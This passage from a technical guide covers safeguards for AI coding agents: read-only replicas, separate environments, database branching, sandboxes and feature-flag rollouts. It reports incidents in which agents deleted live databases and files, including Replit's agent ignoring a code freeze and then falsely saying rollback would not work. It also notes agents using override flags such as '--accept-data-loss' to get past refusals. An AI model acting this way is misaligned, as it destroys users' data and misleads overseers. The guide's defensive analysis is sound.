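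Somebody also has to choose the restricted role. Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, runs an agent's queries as a read-only database user if the connector's web address includes `read_only=true`. The database enforces the limit, but a developer or a coding agent might edit the configuration file that contains that setting. Supabase recommends the setting by default and includes it when users copy the address from its dashboard. However, in a feature request to Supabase, a user complains that the official way to connect Claude doesn't offer the setting and gives Claude write access to every project in the organisation.

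Few people seem to turn on such a setting themselves. According to Model Context Protocol, about 17 per cent of users enable the read-only mode of GitHub's server. AWS's connector for its Aurora DSQL database has a safer design because, according to AWS Labs, it blocks writes unless someone starts it with an option that allows them.

On a replica, even a role with every write permission can't change the data. This protection lasts only while the server remains a replica. If the primary fails, administrators may promote the replica to primary. PostgreSQL keeps existing sessions connected during the promotion, so an agent already connected to the replica could then change data if its role permits writes.

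The agent might also reach the primary directly. A PostgreSQL replica of this kind copies the primary's users and passwords, so the same login will often work on both servers. PlanetScale's connector sends read queries to a replica by default, but the caller can choose the primary by setting `use_replica` to false. In that design, the replica mainly takes load off the primary, and a temporary read-only role prevents writes. A company that wants protection should use a replica and also give the agent a role that can't write even on the primary.

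Neither helps if the agent can find another credential that can write to the primary. Replit, whose agent deleted a live database in July 2025, now lets its agent read production only through a replica. Replit's *Development and production databases* explains that the database address in the agent's sessions points to the development copy, while the published app has a separate address for production. But a project's secrets can also include connections that users have added to outside databases. Replit's replica doesn't protect an outside production database if the credential stored there can write to it.

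### Acting on old data

An agent with no write access to the database can still do damage elsewhere by acting on what it read. Suppose the shop chain wants to keep 100 kettles in its warehouse. The agent reads the stock from a replica that is five seconds behind and orders any shortfall through a supplier's website.

| Time | Stock on the primary | Stock on the replica | Event |
|---|---:|---:|---|
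| 09:59:59 | 12 | 12 | a delivery is waiting |
| 10:00:00 | 92 | 12 | staff record 80 new kettles |
| 10:00:03 | 92 | 12 | the agent reads 12 and orders 88 |
| 10:00:05 | 92 | 92 | the replica catches up |

The correct order was 8 kettles. When the 88 arrive, the warehouse will have 180 if it sells none in the meantime. The database contains no error to fix, because the mistake is an order in the supplier's system.

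Administrators can measure the delay by comparing the latest position in the primary's log with the position the replica has reached. A tool could return that delay with each result, or return an error if the delay is too long. PostgreSQL can also make the primary wait to confirm a change until chosen replicas have replayed it. Queries on those replicas then reflect every confirmed change, but each write takes longer, and a slow replica delays the shop's own software.

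Checking the stock when the order is placed is probably better. The program that places the order can read the stock from the primary and reject the order if the figure differs from the one the agent used. This also catches changes made after the agent read the figure. An agent may spend several minutes on other steps before acting on a number, so even one read from the primary could be out of date.

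The same delay can mislead an agent about its own work. If a separate program records an order for the agent on the primary and the agent immediately checks the replica, the order may not be there yet. The agent might then conclude that the order failed and place it again.

### Long queries

Companies used replicas to spread load long before they had agents. Supabase's *Read replicas* recommends them for reports and other heavy work that would otherwise slow production, and AWS's *Reader endpoints for Amazon Aurora* describes sending queries to replicas to reduce the load on the primary. An agent can easily write a query that compares every order with every other order. On a replica, that query can slow other readers, but it doesn't take processing time from the server that handles sales.

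An agent's queries on a replica can still conflict with changes the replica replays from the primary's log. PostgreSQL keeps old versions of changed rows for as long as a running query might need them, then removes them. By default, the primary checks only its own queries, so it may remove row versions that an agent's query on the replica is still using. The replica then has to replay that removal. The same conflict occurs if an administrator deletes a table on the primary while the agent is reading it on the replica.

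The replica can postpone the replay until the query finishes, but it must then postpone every later change too. If the administrator sets no limit, an agent's hour-long query can leave everyone else on that replica with data nearly an hour old. The kettle order would be far more likely to go wrong on such a replica than on one five seconds behind.

Alternatively, the administrator can set a maximum delay, after which PostgreSQL cancels the conflicting query. An agent can usually retry, but PostgreSQL may keep cancelling its longer queries on a busy table. With `hot_standby_feedback` turned on, the replica reports to the primary which old rows its queries need. This avoids most cancellations, but the primary accumulates dead rows, which take up space. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, this is no worse than if the same queries had run on the primary.

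It makes sense to give agents their own replica, with a short time limit on each query. The connector for Google's Cloud SQL databases already has a similar limit, and Google Cloud warns that queries longer than 30 seconds can time out. A replica kept ready to replace the primary is a poor place for experimental queries because it has to stay up to date.

### Everything the agent can read

By default, a replica holds all the data on the primary, including any home addresses, medical notes and salaries. An agent with read access could paste a customer's address into a public bug report, and restoring the database from a backup would not undo that disclosure.

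This is why database hosts disagree about whether agents should see production at all. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) advises developers to "never connect AI agents directly to production data". Supabase introduced read-only mode because people feared that a model would delete or change their data. It later came to see instructions planted in the data as the more serious problem, because an agent that follows them needs only read access to find private information. Its current guidance still recommends a development project with invented or disguised data, and offers read-only mode for people who must connect to real data.

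Replit, by contrast, lets its agent query production through the replica. This is useful when a developer wants to know why one customer's invoice is wrong, because a disguised copy of that customer's records may not contain the fault. Supabase's rule seems right for medical notes, but a replica with a restricted role is reasonable for stock levels.

Google Cloud's *Best practices for securing agent interactions with Model Context Protocol* recommends a separate identity for each agent and describes databases that can limit that identity's access to particular tables or columns. In PostgreSQL, administrators have to set these permissions on the primary, because `GRANT` and `REVOKE` don't work on a replica. The replica then copies the permissions from the primary.

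An agent limited to certain tables can still reveal rows it shouldn't. Google Cloud describes a chat agent that helps customers find their orders and has permission to read the whole orders table. If its only tool runs any query it writes, one customer may persuade it to reveal another's order, and instructions to the agent typically don't prevent this. Google Cloud recommends a narrower tool, such as `lookup_active_order`, in which ordinary software supplies the customer's identity and the agent can't change it.

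Credentials stored in the replicated data belong in K, the set of credentials the agent can reach. If the shop's database contains the key for its payment provider, an agent that can't change the database could still use that key to issue refunds. A company should keep such keys out of the replicated database, or at least stop the agent from reading the table that holds them.

The permission that a replica uses to receive the log is also unsuitable for an agent. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, an account with this permission can't change data on the primary but can easily extract privileged information from the log. An agent should log in to the replica as an ordinary reader.

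According to PostgreSQL's documentation, a function run on a replica can still write to a remote database or carry out other operations outside the database, even though the transaction is read-only locally. For example, a function that sends an email might still send it when run on a replica. Administrators should check which functions the agent's role can run and block any that reach other systems.

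### How a read-only agent gets a change made

Agents that can only read can still prepare changes for another program to carry out. To correct the Leeds branch's opening time, an agent can find the row on the replica and write this command:

`UPDATE branches SET opens = '09:00' WHERE id = 14 AND opens = '10:00'`

A person reviews the command, and a separate program runs it on the primary with a credential that the agent can't reach. The command's last condition protects against a stale read. If a colleague has already changed the opening time, no row matches and the command changes nothing. The program can also run the command inside a transaction and cancel the transaction unless exactly one row changed. Its credential can be limited to updating the `branches` table.

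Developers usually change a database's structure, for example by adding a column, with a migration. This is a file of commands that they keep with the program's code and can apply to each copy of the database. On Supabase, an agent can prepare a migration on a branch, which is a development copy of the project, and the `merge_branch` tool then applies it to production. Supabase's read-only mode disables the tools that create branches, apply migrations and merge branches. A company that wants the agent to read production and also write migrations therefore needs two connections, a read-only one for production and another for migrations. It should also withhold `merge_branch` from the agent, which could otherwise apply its own migration to production without a review.

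Replit makes the review part of publishing an app. Its agent can freely change the structure of the development database. When the user publishes the app, Replit works out which changes the production database needs, flags any that could remove data, and lets the user test the app on a copy of production with the changes applied. It changes the live database only after the user approves.

This process still depends on the user to review changes carefully. If the agent renamed a column, Replit asks the user to confirm that it is a rename and warns that the data will otherwise be lost. A user who answers carelessly can delete a column of live data, even though the agent can only read the production database.

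## Separate development, staging and production environments

An agent that writes software has to make changes to test its work, which a read-only connection doesn't allow. Companies therefore give it a separate environment, with its own databases, servers and settings, where it can run almost any command. If the agent deletes every table in development, the company loses only some test data and perhaps an afternoon's work, provided the agent can't reach production from there.

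### What has to differ

| Part | In separate environments | What can happen if the environments share it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud account | production has an account of its own | one control-plane key deletes both databases |
| Network routes | development machines can't connect to the production database | a copied production password works from the agent's machine |
| Credentials | each key works in one environment only | a key left in a staging file changes production |
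| Data stores | each environment has its own databases, files and backups | a test that empties a table empties the live one |
| Outside services | tests use practice accounts for email and payments | a test emails real customers or charges their cards |

Giving staging and production resources different names in one cloud account doesn't by itself separate the environments. Suppose the shop chain creates two databases, `shop-staging` and `shop-production`, in the same account and gives its agent a key that manages databases there. Before deleting a database, the provider checks that the key permits deletion and that the named database exists, but not whether the database is for staging or production. If a setting in the agent's script mistakenly names `shop-production`, the provider deletes the live database.

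An administrator could limit the key to databases whose names begin with `shop-staging`, but would need similar rules for disks, file stores and backups. If staging and production are in separate accounts, a key issued for staging can't be used in production until someone grants it access, so a forgotten rule is more likely to block the agent than to cause an accident.

A company needs most of these separations at once. PocketOS had a staging environment, but its agent found a token that also worked in production. Blocking network traffic between the two databases wouldn't have helped, because the agent sent its command to Railway's public control plane and never connected to the production database.

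### One database for testing and production at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry community SaaStr, was building an app by describing it to Replit's agent. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit used one database for preview, testing and production at the time, so any test that changed the database also changed the live data.

Lemkin had declared a freeze on code and actions. Instructions in a project file also required the agent to get permission before changing anything and to show every proposed change first. The agent still ran `npm run db:push`, which starts a script stored in the project. Scripts with this name usually change a database's structure to match the one described in the code. Madden (2026), who leads the engineering team for Prisma's open-source database software, explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production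 Database* that such commands are for development and delete any data that no longer fits.

The live records covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune reported. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but it did, and he recovered the data. He described the project as a demonstration app that held real data, and estimated that he had lost about 100 hours of work. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement from an agent. After an accident, staff should check the provider's backups themselves before they rebuild anything or give up.

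Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development deleting production data "should never be possible". Replit began giving each app separate development and production databases, and the `db:push` command would now change only the development one. Replit's *Production Databases* says that the agent can't modify production, although users can still edit live data by hand.

The agent's changes to the database's structure now reach production only when the user publishes the app, so an accident like Lemkin's would require both a bad change by the agent and a user who publishes it.

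### A comparison that erased a database

A year later another developer lost a live database to a command meant only to make a comparison. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's production database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the loss to 28 July and quotes the developer's Reddit post, which says that Claude Code wiped the database within ten minutes of the developer first trying it, and that weaker models had never done so on the same project.

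The command was `prisma migrate diff`. Prisma's *diff* describes it as comparing two sources for a database's structure and printing the migration that would turn the first into the second. Nothing in that description suggests that the command writes to a database. But one of the sources can be a folder of migrations, and no single file in such a folder describes the finished structure. One file may create the `branches` table, and a file written months later may add a column to it. To find out what they produce together, Prisma runs them:

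1. Prisma takes a spare database, called the shadow database, and makes sure it is empty.
2. It runs every migration there, in order.
3. It reads the structure that results.
4. It compares this structure with the other source and prints the difference.

The shadow database has to start empty because leftover tables would make the early migrations fail or distort the result. Prisma's *About the shadow database* says Prisma normally creates this database and deletes it afterwards. Some cloud hosts don't let programs create databases, so developers have to make one by hand and give Prisma its address. Prisma resets this manually created database at the start of a run. The page warns developers not to use the same address for the main and shadow databases, because that might delete all their data.

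The agent supplied the production address as the shadow database. Prisma then cleared the live database and began to rebuild it from an outdated folder of migrations, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab. The reset affected all 22 tables and removed the site's users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, no longer existed because the old migrations had never created them. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild parts of the site.

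People make this mistake without an agent too. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a Railway forum post that doesn't mention an agent, azarapersi describes running the same comparison with a production address and losing every table in a live business's database. There were no backups, and Railway replied that it couldn't restore the data.

Madden argues that the tools are at fault for such losses, not the agents. He was promoting Prisma 8, which plans migrations without a shadow database, but azarapersi's loss supports his argument. Prisma removed the `--shadow-database-url` option from this command in version 7, so the July project probably used an older version. Version 7 still reads the shadow database's address from a configuration file, where a developer or agent can make the same mistake.

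A command's name may not show what it will do to the database it is given. A filter that looks for `DROP` would have let `prisma migrate diff` through, and a person asked to approve it would quite likely have agreed, because its name suggests a comparison. If the agent had held only the address of a development database, the same mistake would have destroyed only some test data.

Production doesn't need this command. Prisma's *Development and production* describes `migrate deploy`, which applies pending migrations without resetting the database or using a shadow database. A release program can run `migrate deploy` with a credential the agent can't access.

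### Testing a migration on a database branch

Many migration faults appear only with real quantities of data, so an empty development database is a poor place to test. A full copy of production is more realistic, but copying a large database takes time and doubles the storage. Several database hosts offer branches, which are writable copies that share unchanged data with the original.

The method is called copy-on-write. A database stores its tables in pages, which are small blocks of a fixed size. A new branch starts with references to its parent's pages instead of copies. When the agent changes a row on the branch, the database makes a new version of the page containing that row for the branch, and the parent keeps the old one. Suppose the shop's database takes up 80 GB in pages of 8 KB, or about ten million pages. If the agent changes 1,000 of them, the branch needs about 8 MB of additional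 storage. If a migration fills in a new column for every customer, the database has to copy nearly every page of the customer table.

*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to branch a database. Neon, a host for PostgreSQL databases, marks the point in the write-ahead log where the branch begins, and from there the parent and the branch have separate logs. Neon rebuilds a page from the log when a query needs it. Dolt, a database modelled on the version-control program Git, stores its data as a tree, and a new branch is just a new pointer to the top of that tree.

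In the researchers' example, an agent adds loyalty tiers to a customer table. It creates a branch, B1, and adds an empty `tier` column there. It then creates B2 from B1 and fills in each customer's tier based on their payments. Tests on B2 show that almost every customer is in the lowest tier, so the agent discards B2, returns to B1 and creates B3 with new thresholds. The tests on B3 pass.

In the example, the agent then merges B3 into the main database. On a live system, it is safer for the agent to submit the migration as a file for review, with the row counts before and after the migration and the time it took. Neon can't merge branches anyway. Running the file on production also covers customers who joined after the agent created the branch.

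Ang and colleagues compared the two systems by simulating agents' work. In one test, five agents each developed software in 20 steps, and every step created a branch, changed its structure and data, and ran queries.

| Measure | Neon | Dolt |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a branch | 25 times slower than Dolt | almost instant |
| Switching to a branch | 1,500 times slower than Dolt | almost instant |
| Reading data as branches and changes build up | almost no slowdown | 5 to 4,000 times slower |
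| Steps finished in two hours, software test | 25 of 100 | all |
| Extra storage, software test | 4.0 GB | 93.1 MB |

Neon starts a separate computing server for each branch, which keeps queries fast but explains much of the delay. Its hosted service allowed only 20 such branches at once, so the software test stopped there. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers reached Neon over a network but ran Dolt on their own server. They also caution that Neon's storage figures are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Still, Neon used over 40 times as much storage as Dolt for a quarter of the steps, which they attribute to schema changes that filled in data across whole tables.

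None of the systems finished all five of the researchers' workloads, some of which needed 1,000 branches. A company whose agent tests one migration at a time will rarely reach these limits, so it matters more whether the branch shares a server with production. All of Dolt's branches run in a single process, and its total read speed stopped rising at four branches. *Git4Data* (2026) ran 1,000 agents at once on another system and found that the branches added very little overhead, but the shared processors and disks became the bottleneck. An agent's heavy tests should therefore run on a separate server. PostgreSQL 18 can also make quick clones on some file systems, but it must first disconnect everyone from the original database, which rules it out for a busy shop.

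On many services, a control-plane key that can create and delete branches may also be able to delete the parent. So a separate program should create the branch and give the agent a login for that branch only.

A database branch covers only the database, but agents also use files, caches, running programs and outside services, as *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) points out. The paper gives the example of an agent that inspects a database from a Python program. Branching only the database may leave the program working from outdated information about the database's structure, while branching only the program lets its experimental changes reach the shared database. The paper's system, Checkpoint-lite, uses database branches where they exist and copies the state of the whole operating system where necessary.

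### What separate environments let through

Programs usually choose an environment by reading an address from a file or a command, and a wrong address looks much like a right one. Madden describes an agent that was asked to change one field of a database and deleted 87 tables, because a settings file pointed to production. When a tool refuses to run a destructive command unattended, its error message may name the option that overrides the refusal, such as `--accept-data-loss`, which the agent can then use.

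Prisma 8 adds a check for wrong addresses. Each database holds a marker that records the version of its structure, and a migration runs only if the marker matches the migration's starting version. This stops a migration sent to the wrong address, as Madden writes, but only if the two databases are at different versions. If staging and production are both at version 12, a migration from 12 to 13 meant for staging will also run on production. A login that works only in staging prevents this, because the production server rejects it whatever the version.

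Test environments also drift from production. In the Supabase case, the migrations folder no longer matched the live database, and `migrate deploy` doesn't check for such differences. Replit's development databases have run on its own infrastructure since December 2025, while production runs on Neon. The two differ in settings, storage limits and connection behaviour, so a test that passes on one can fail on the other.

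Even identical software can behave differently with different data. Replit lists adding a required field without a default value among the changes that need care. This works on an empty test table, but a live table already has rows with no value for the new field. The amount of data also matters, because a migration that takes a second on 500 test orders might lock a table of 50 million long enough to stop sales. Tests on a recent branch of the production database would probably catch both problems.

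The more closely a test copy resembles production, the more personal data it tends to contain. A branch of the shop's live database, like a replica, holds every customer's name and address, and developers often guard test systems less carefully than production. The company can copy production once, replace the names, addresses and card details with invented ones, and let agents branch from that copy. The copy keeps the same number of rows and most of their structure.

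Using real contact details in a test environment is riskier if that environment shares an email service with production. Suppose an agent in staging tests a notice about late deliveries on a copied table of 40,000 customers. The database is separate, but the staging software still holds the live email key, so 40,000 people receive the notice, and deleting the branch doesn't recall it. The same applies to testing refunds with a live payment key. Test environments need their own keys, preferably for accounts that can't reach real people or real money.

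Separate environments also don't protect production data from a destructive migration that somebody has approved. If an agent's migration deletes the `loyalty_points` column in development, the tests may all pass because the new code doesn't use it. If somebody then approves the migration, it deletes the column in production.

Prisma 8 labels each operation in a migration as additive, widening, data or destructive, so a company can let additive changes through after ordinary tests and require a second reviewer for destructive ones. The company can also split the deletion of a column into two releases. The first stops using the column but keeps its data, and the second deletes the column weeks later, after staff have had time to notice whether anything still depends on it.

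### Agents on a developer's own machine

Many coding agents run on a developer's own computer under the developer's user account, so they can change nearly every file the developer can, even outside the folder they are supposed to work in.

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds from a project analysing historical stock options data. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer had told the agent to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven repairs went well, but the last required the agent to rebuild the "mirror", the folder that held the test copy.

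*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of the cause. An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote another to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk, in this case the live project. The agent's script followed them and deleted files there. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the mirror.

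SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the same cause, but all these reports rely on the developer's own analysis. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the developer's post has since disappeared from Reddit, and Antipov found no independent confirmation of the number of files. The explanation is plausible, since deletion scripts that follow links are a well-known hazard. If it is right, the agent tried to obey its instructions, but 614 folders in the supposedly separate mirror linked to the live project.

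Shorter commands have done similar damage. Docker describes a case in which Claude, asked to do routine maintenance, ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three names are project folders, but `~/` is the user's home directory, so the command also deleted documents, photographs and stored passwords. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent mistook the home directory for a temporary backup.

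A sandbox, in which the operating system checks every attempt by a command to write or delete a file, would have stopped the `~/` deletion from reaching files outside the project. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code lets commands change files in the current working directory and blocks changes elsewhere. The core of the operating system enforces this restriction whatever the command tries to do, according to University of Vermont guidance.

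A sandbox should have blocked the deletion of the 48,218 files if the agent's working directory was the mirror and the live project lay outside it. If one directory contained both, the sandbox would have allowed the deletions. However, the developer was using Windows, and Anthropic doesn't support this sandbox on Windows itself. Windows users have to run the agent in a container, a virtual machine or WSL2, a Linux system that runs inside Windows.

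By default, an agent running in WSL2 can still read the developer's Windows files. SoluTerminal's *Running Claude Code and Codex on Windows* (2026) points out that WSL makes the Windows drives available in a folder called `/mnt/c`. The guide recommends turning this off and keeping projects inside the Linux system.

Anthropic also warns that its sandbox isn't enough for an agent that runs unattended, because it covers only shell commands. Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. Claude may also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, and if the user agrees, that command runs without the sandbox's protection. A container or virtual machine covers everything the agent runs, provided the developer doesn't connect the live folders to it.

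Developers often give each agent its own folder with `git worktree`, a Git command that creates an extra working copy of a project. This stops agents from overwriting each other's edits, but a command run in one folder can still reach files in another. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) instead uses copy-on-write, intercepting every file operation and giving an agent a private copy of a file when the agent first writes to it. Agents share the files they haven't changed, which saves space on projects with large data files.

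The script that deleted the developer's 48,218 files also deleted most of `.git`, the folder, usually inside the project, where Git keeps the project's history. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents, so it could not restore those files. The developer admitted having no current copy in a remote repository.

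## Feature flags and gradual release of agent-written changes

An agent's change can pass every test in staging and still fail when real customers use it. Separating deployment from release lets a company limit how many customers the failure affects. *AI Coding Is Faster. Why Is Shipping Still Hard?*, by the feature-flag vendor FeatBit, defines deployment as making code available to run and release as determining which users receive the new behaviour.

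Suppose the shop chain's agent rewrites the code that calculates delivery charges. On Monday the company installs the new code on every server, but the website keeps using the old calculation. On Tuesday staff turn on the new calculation for one customer in a hundred. If the charges are wrong, they can return those customers to the old calculation within seconds, because the old code is still installed.

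The switch is a feature flag, a setting that the program reads while it runs. Programmers used feature flags before coding agents existed. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) cites a 2021 study of how programmers use flags to separate deployment from release.

### How a flag chooses users

In the shop's code, the flag is an ordinary condition. If `new-delivery-charge` is on for this customer, the program runs the new calculation, and otherwise it runs the old one. To find out whether the flag is on, the flag software joins the flag's name to the customer's ID and applies a hash function, which turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The remainder after dividing by 100 puts the customer in one of 100 groups, numbered 0 to 99:

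group = hash(flag name + user ID) mod 100

At an exposure of p per cent, groups 0 to p − 1 get the new calculation. A customer in group 37 gets the old one at 1, 5 and 25 per cent, and the new one from 38 per cent upwards. Raising p only adds groups, so no customer goes back to the old calculation as the release grows. Cloudflare's *Introducing Flagship* (2026), which announced the company's flag service, describes the same behaviour for a release that goes from 5 to 10, 50 and 100 per cent. Including the flag's name in the hash groups customers differently for each flag. Without it, the same 1 per cent of customers would be the first to get every new feature.

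The program also needs a default for times when it can't read the flag. Cloudflare's service then returns a value that the programmer wrote into the code, and that value should select the old behaviour. Such a failure happened in June 2025, when an outage at Google Cloud affected Harness, another seller of flag software. Harness reported that its flag service recovered slowly because some customers' programs kept retrying and overloaded it.

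The automatic stop needs a measurement, a threshold and a response, all chosen before the release. *Ship AI-built code with AgentControl or CodeControl*, a guide from the flag vendor LaunchDarkly, suggests releasing a change to 5 to 10 per cent of traffic at first. If the error rate crosses the threshold, the software can withdraw the change from all traffic without waiting for a person.

### How much a small first stage catches

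If a service receives r requests a second, a share e of them run the new code, and a share q of those fail, then t seconds of exposure cause

r · e · q · t

failed requests. Take a service with 1,000 requests a second and a fault that breaks half the requests that reach it. If the automatic stop takes 300 seconds to act, 1,500 requests fail at 1 per cent exposure and 150,000 fail at full release.

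Rare faults take longer to appear in a small group. If each request fails independently with probability q, the chance that n requests all succeed is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a small q, this falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/q, so if a fault affects one request in 100,000, it takes about 300,000 requests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

| Exposure | Requests a second on the new code | Failures in 300 seconds if half fail | Wait for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-100,000 fault |
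|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 10 | 1,500 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 10% | 100 | 15,000 | 50 minutes |
| 100% | 1,000 | 150,000 | 5 minutes |

A ten-minute stage at 1 per cent covers 6,000 requests, which is enough to reveal a fault that affects one request in 2,000 but probably not a much rarer one.

One failure is seldom reason enough to stop a release, because the old code sometimes fails too. Suppose 0.5 per cent of requests normally fail and the new code doubles that rate. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate needs about 4,700 requests on each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If each version receives ten requests a second, that takes about eight minutes.

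These calculations assume that ordinary requests reach the faulty code. Extending the first stage in March won't reveal a mistake in the shop's Christmas discount.

### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

Google had this problem with Service Control, the program that checks whether requests to its cloud services are authorised and within quota. On 29 May 2025 Google added extra quota checks and installed the new version region by region. The faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the installation, so every region appeared healthy.

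On 12 June an automated update added a policy with blank fields to Service Control's database, which copied it around the world within seconds. The new code failed on the blank fields in every region, and Service Control crashed repeatedly. Gmail and dozens of other Google products returned errors. The outage lasted three hours, according to Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), a copy of Google's status updates.

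Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), published by a customer affected by the outage, reproduces Google's full incident report. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes. The new code had a "red button" to turn it off, but they didn't finish applying it everywhere until 40 minutes into the incident. Most regions then recovered. In the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database, and recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes.

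In its report, Google blames the crash on missing error handling and the lack of a feature flag, and concludes that a flag would have let it catch the fault in staging. That seems too confident, because staging would have revealed the fault only if somebody had tried a policy with blank fields there while the flag was on. If staff had turned the flag on everywhere before such a policy existed, the crash could have been just as widespread. Google also promised to roll out replicated data in steps, which would have limited this accident whatever the flag's setting.

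The arithmetic above also fails when a fault crashes the whole program. If one server handles everybody's requests, a request from a single customer in the 1 per cent group can crash it for the other 99 per cent. To contain a crash, a company has to install the new version on a few servers first, as well as limit which users run the new code.

### Cloudflare's kill switch

A kill switch is a flag for turning something off immediately. On 5 December 2025, one caused an outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for other companies' websites.

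Cloudflare engineers were gradually releasing a change that let the company's firewall inspect more of each request, to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in the web framework React. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. The tool had no effect on customers, so the engineers turned it off with a kill switch, which went through a separate system that sends settings to the entire network within seconds.

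Nobody had used the kill switch on this type of rule before. The program skipped the rule as intended, but a later line failed when it tried to read the rule's missing result. According to Cloudflare (2025), the bug had gone undetected for many years. The engineers made the change at 08:47, and by 08:48 it had reached the whole network. Automated alerts led them to declare an incident at 08:50. The affected customers accounted for about 28 per cent of the web traffic Cloudflare served, and nearly all requests to their sites failed until the engineers reversed the change, about 25 minutes after making it.

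Turning a flag off can be as risky as turning it on. If a flag has been on for a year, the system may not have run without it recently. Google Cloud (2025) attributes almost nine hours of trouble with its virtual machines in May 2025 to a configuration change that disabled a flag by mistake. Google Cloud (2026) attributes about two hours of errors in its Gemini services in February 2026 to another configuration change, which sent some requests through faulty code in a safety filter.

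Cloudflare already released its own software in stages, first to employees and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans. It had exempted configuration so that staff could respond to attacks quickly. *Code Orange* (2025), published two weeks after the outage, concludes that near-instant changes are often useful but rarely necessary, and commits Cloudflare to treating configuration like code. Under Cloudflare's existing process for code, each team defines in advance how to measure success or failure, the stages of the release, and what to do if it fails.

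Cloudflare announced in spring 2026 that it had finished this work. Its new system, Snapstone, packages a configuration change, sends it out in stages while monitoring the network, and reverses it automatically if something goes wrong. Teams can use it for control flags like the one involved in December. Cloudflare says that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly.

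A gradual kill switch takes longer to stop the original fault. With a minute's wait after each of three partial stages, the faulty feature stays on for some customers for three more minutes. That delay would have mattered little at Cloudflare, where the testing tool was harming nobody. If a feature is deleting customers' orders, staff would want a switch that turns it off for everyone at once, and they should test that switch in staging and on a small share of production before they need it. LaunchDarkly's guide recommends a similar test, in which staff inject errors outside production and confirm that the automatic stop works.

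### Knight Capital's reused flag

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the American financial regulator, describes how Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after its programmers reused an old flag.

The flag had once turned on a trading function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg had a counter that stopped its orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program without retesting Power Peg, which no longer worked properly. In 2012 programmers wrote a new function, assigned it Power Peg's flag, and planned to delete the old code. A technician then missed one of the eight servers when installing the new code.

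On the morning of 1 August, customers' orders arrived with the flag set to "yes". Seven servers ran the new function, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because its counter was gone. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Orders with the flag still arrived, so those servers began running Power Peg as well.

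Rolling back to the previous version is normally a sensible response to a bad release, and an agent asked to repair this one might well have tried it. Here, the rollback made matters worse because the old code gave the flag another meaning. Programmers can avoid this by giving every flag a new name and deleting the code behind retired flags. According to the SEC's order (SEC, 2013), a check by a second person might also have found the missed server. The SEC adds that an internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

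No AI agent caused these three accidents, but an agent with permission to install code or change flags could make the same changes, and perhaps many more of them in a day.

### Agents and old flags

Flags leave inactive code in a project, and a coding agent may mistake it for the code customers use. In *When Relevant Code Is Wrong*, Assunção and Periyathambi (2026) built a small example application in which different regions ran different versions of a feature. They searched its code and documents for material relevant to six programming tasks. On average, only half of the results from an ordinary search applied to the region in question. Preferring recent material didn't solve this, because one region had gone back to the older version. They tested only the search, not how often an agent would write the wrong change as a result.

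DoorDash, the food delivery company, estimates that an engineer needs one to two hours to remove an old flag by hand. It has more than 56,000 flags and creates about 2,300 a month. In May 2026, 1,659 of its flags were stale, meaning roughly that nobody had changed them for 90 days but the code still referred to them.

*Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) describes how DoorDash gave flag cleanup to agents. One agent looks up the flag's live setting and proposes which behaviour to keep. Once an engineer confirms the choice, a second agent removes the flag and the unused code in its own copy of the project, runs the tests and submits the change for review. The lookup matters because the default in the code may differ from the live setting. If the default is "off" but every customer has the feature, an agent that reads only the code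 could remove the feature.

Of 50 removals, engineers accepted 31 as submitted and 14 after revision, and had to step in on the other five. The average removal took 13.8 minutes and cost $4.79. Chandratre and Datar, who work at DoorDash, saw no bugs from the changes, but with only 50 cases the true bug rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. The agents' most common failure was leaving some dead code behind, which can be serious, since Knight's loss began with dead code.

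### What remains after a flag goes off

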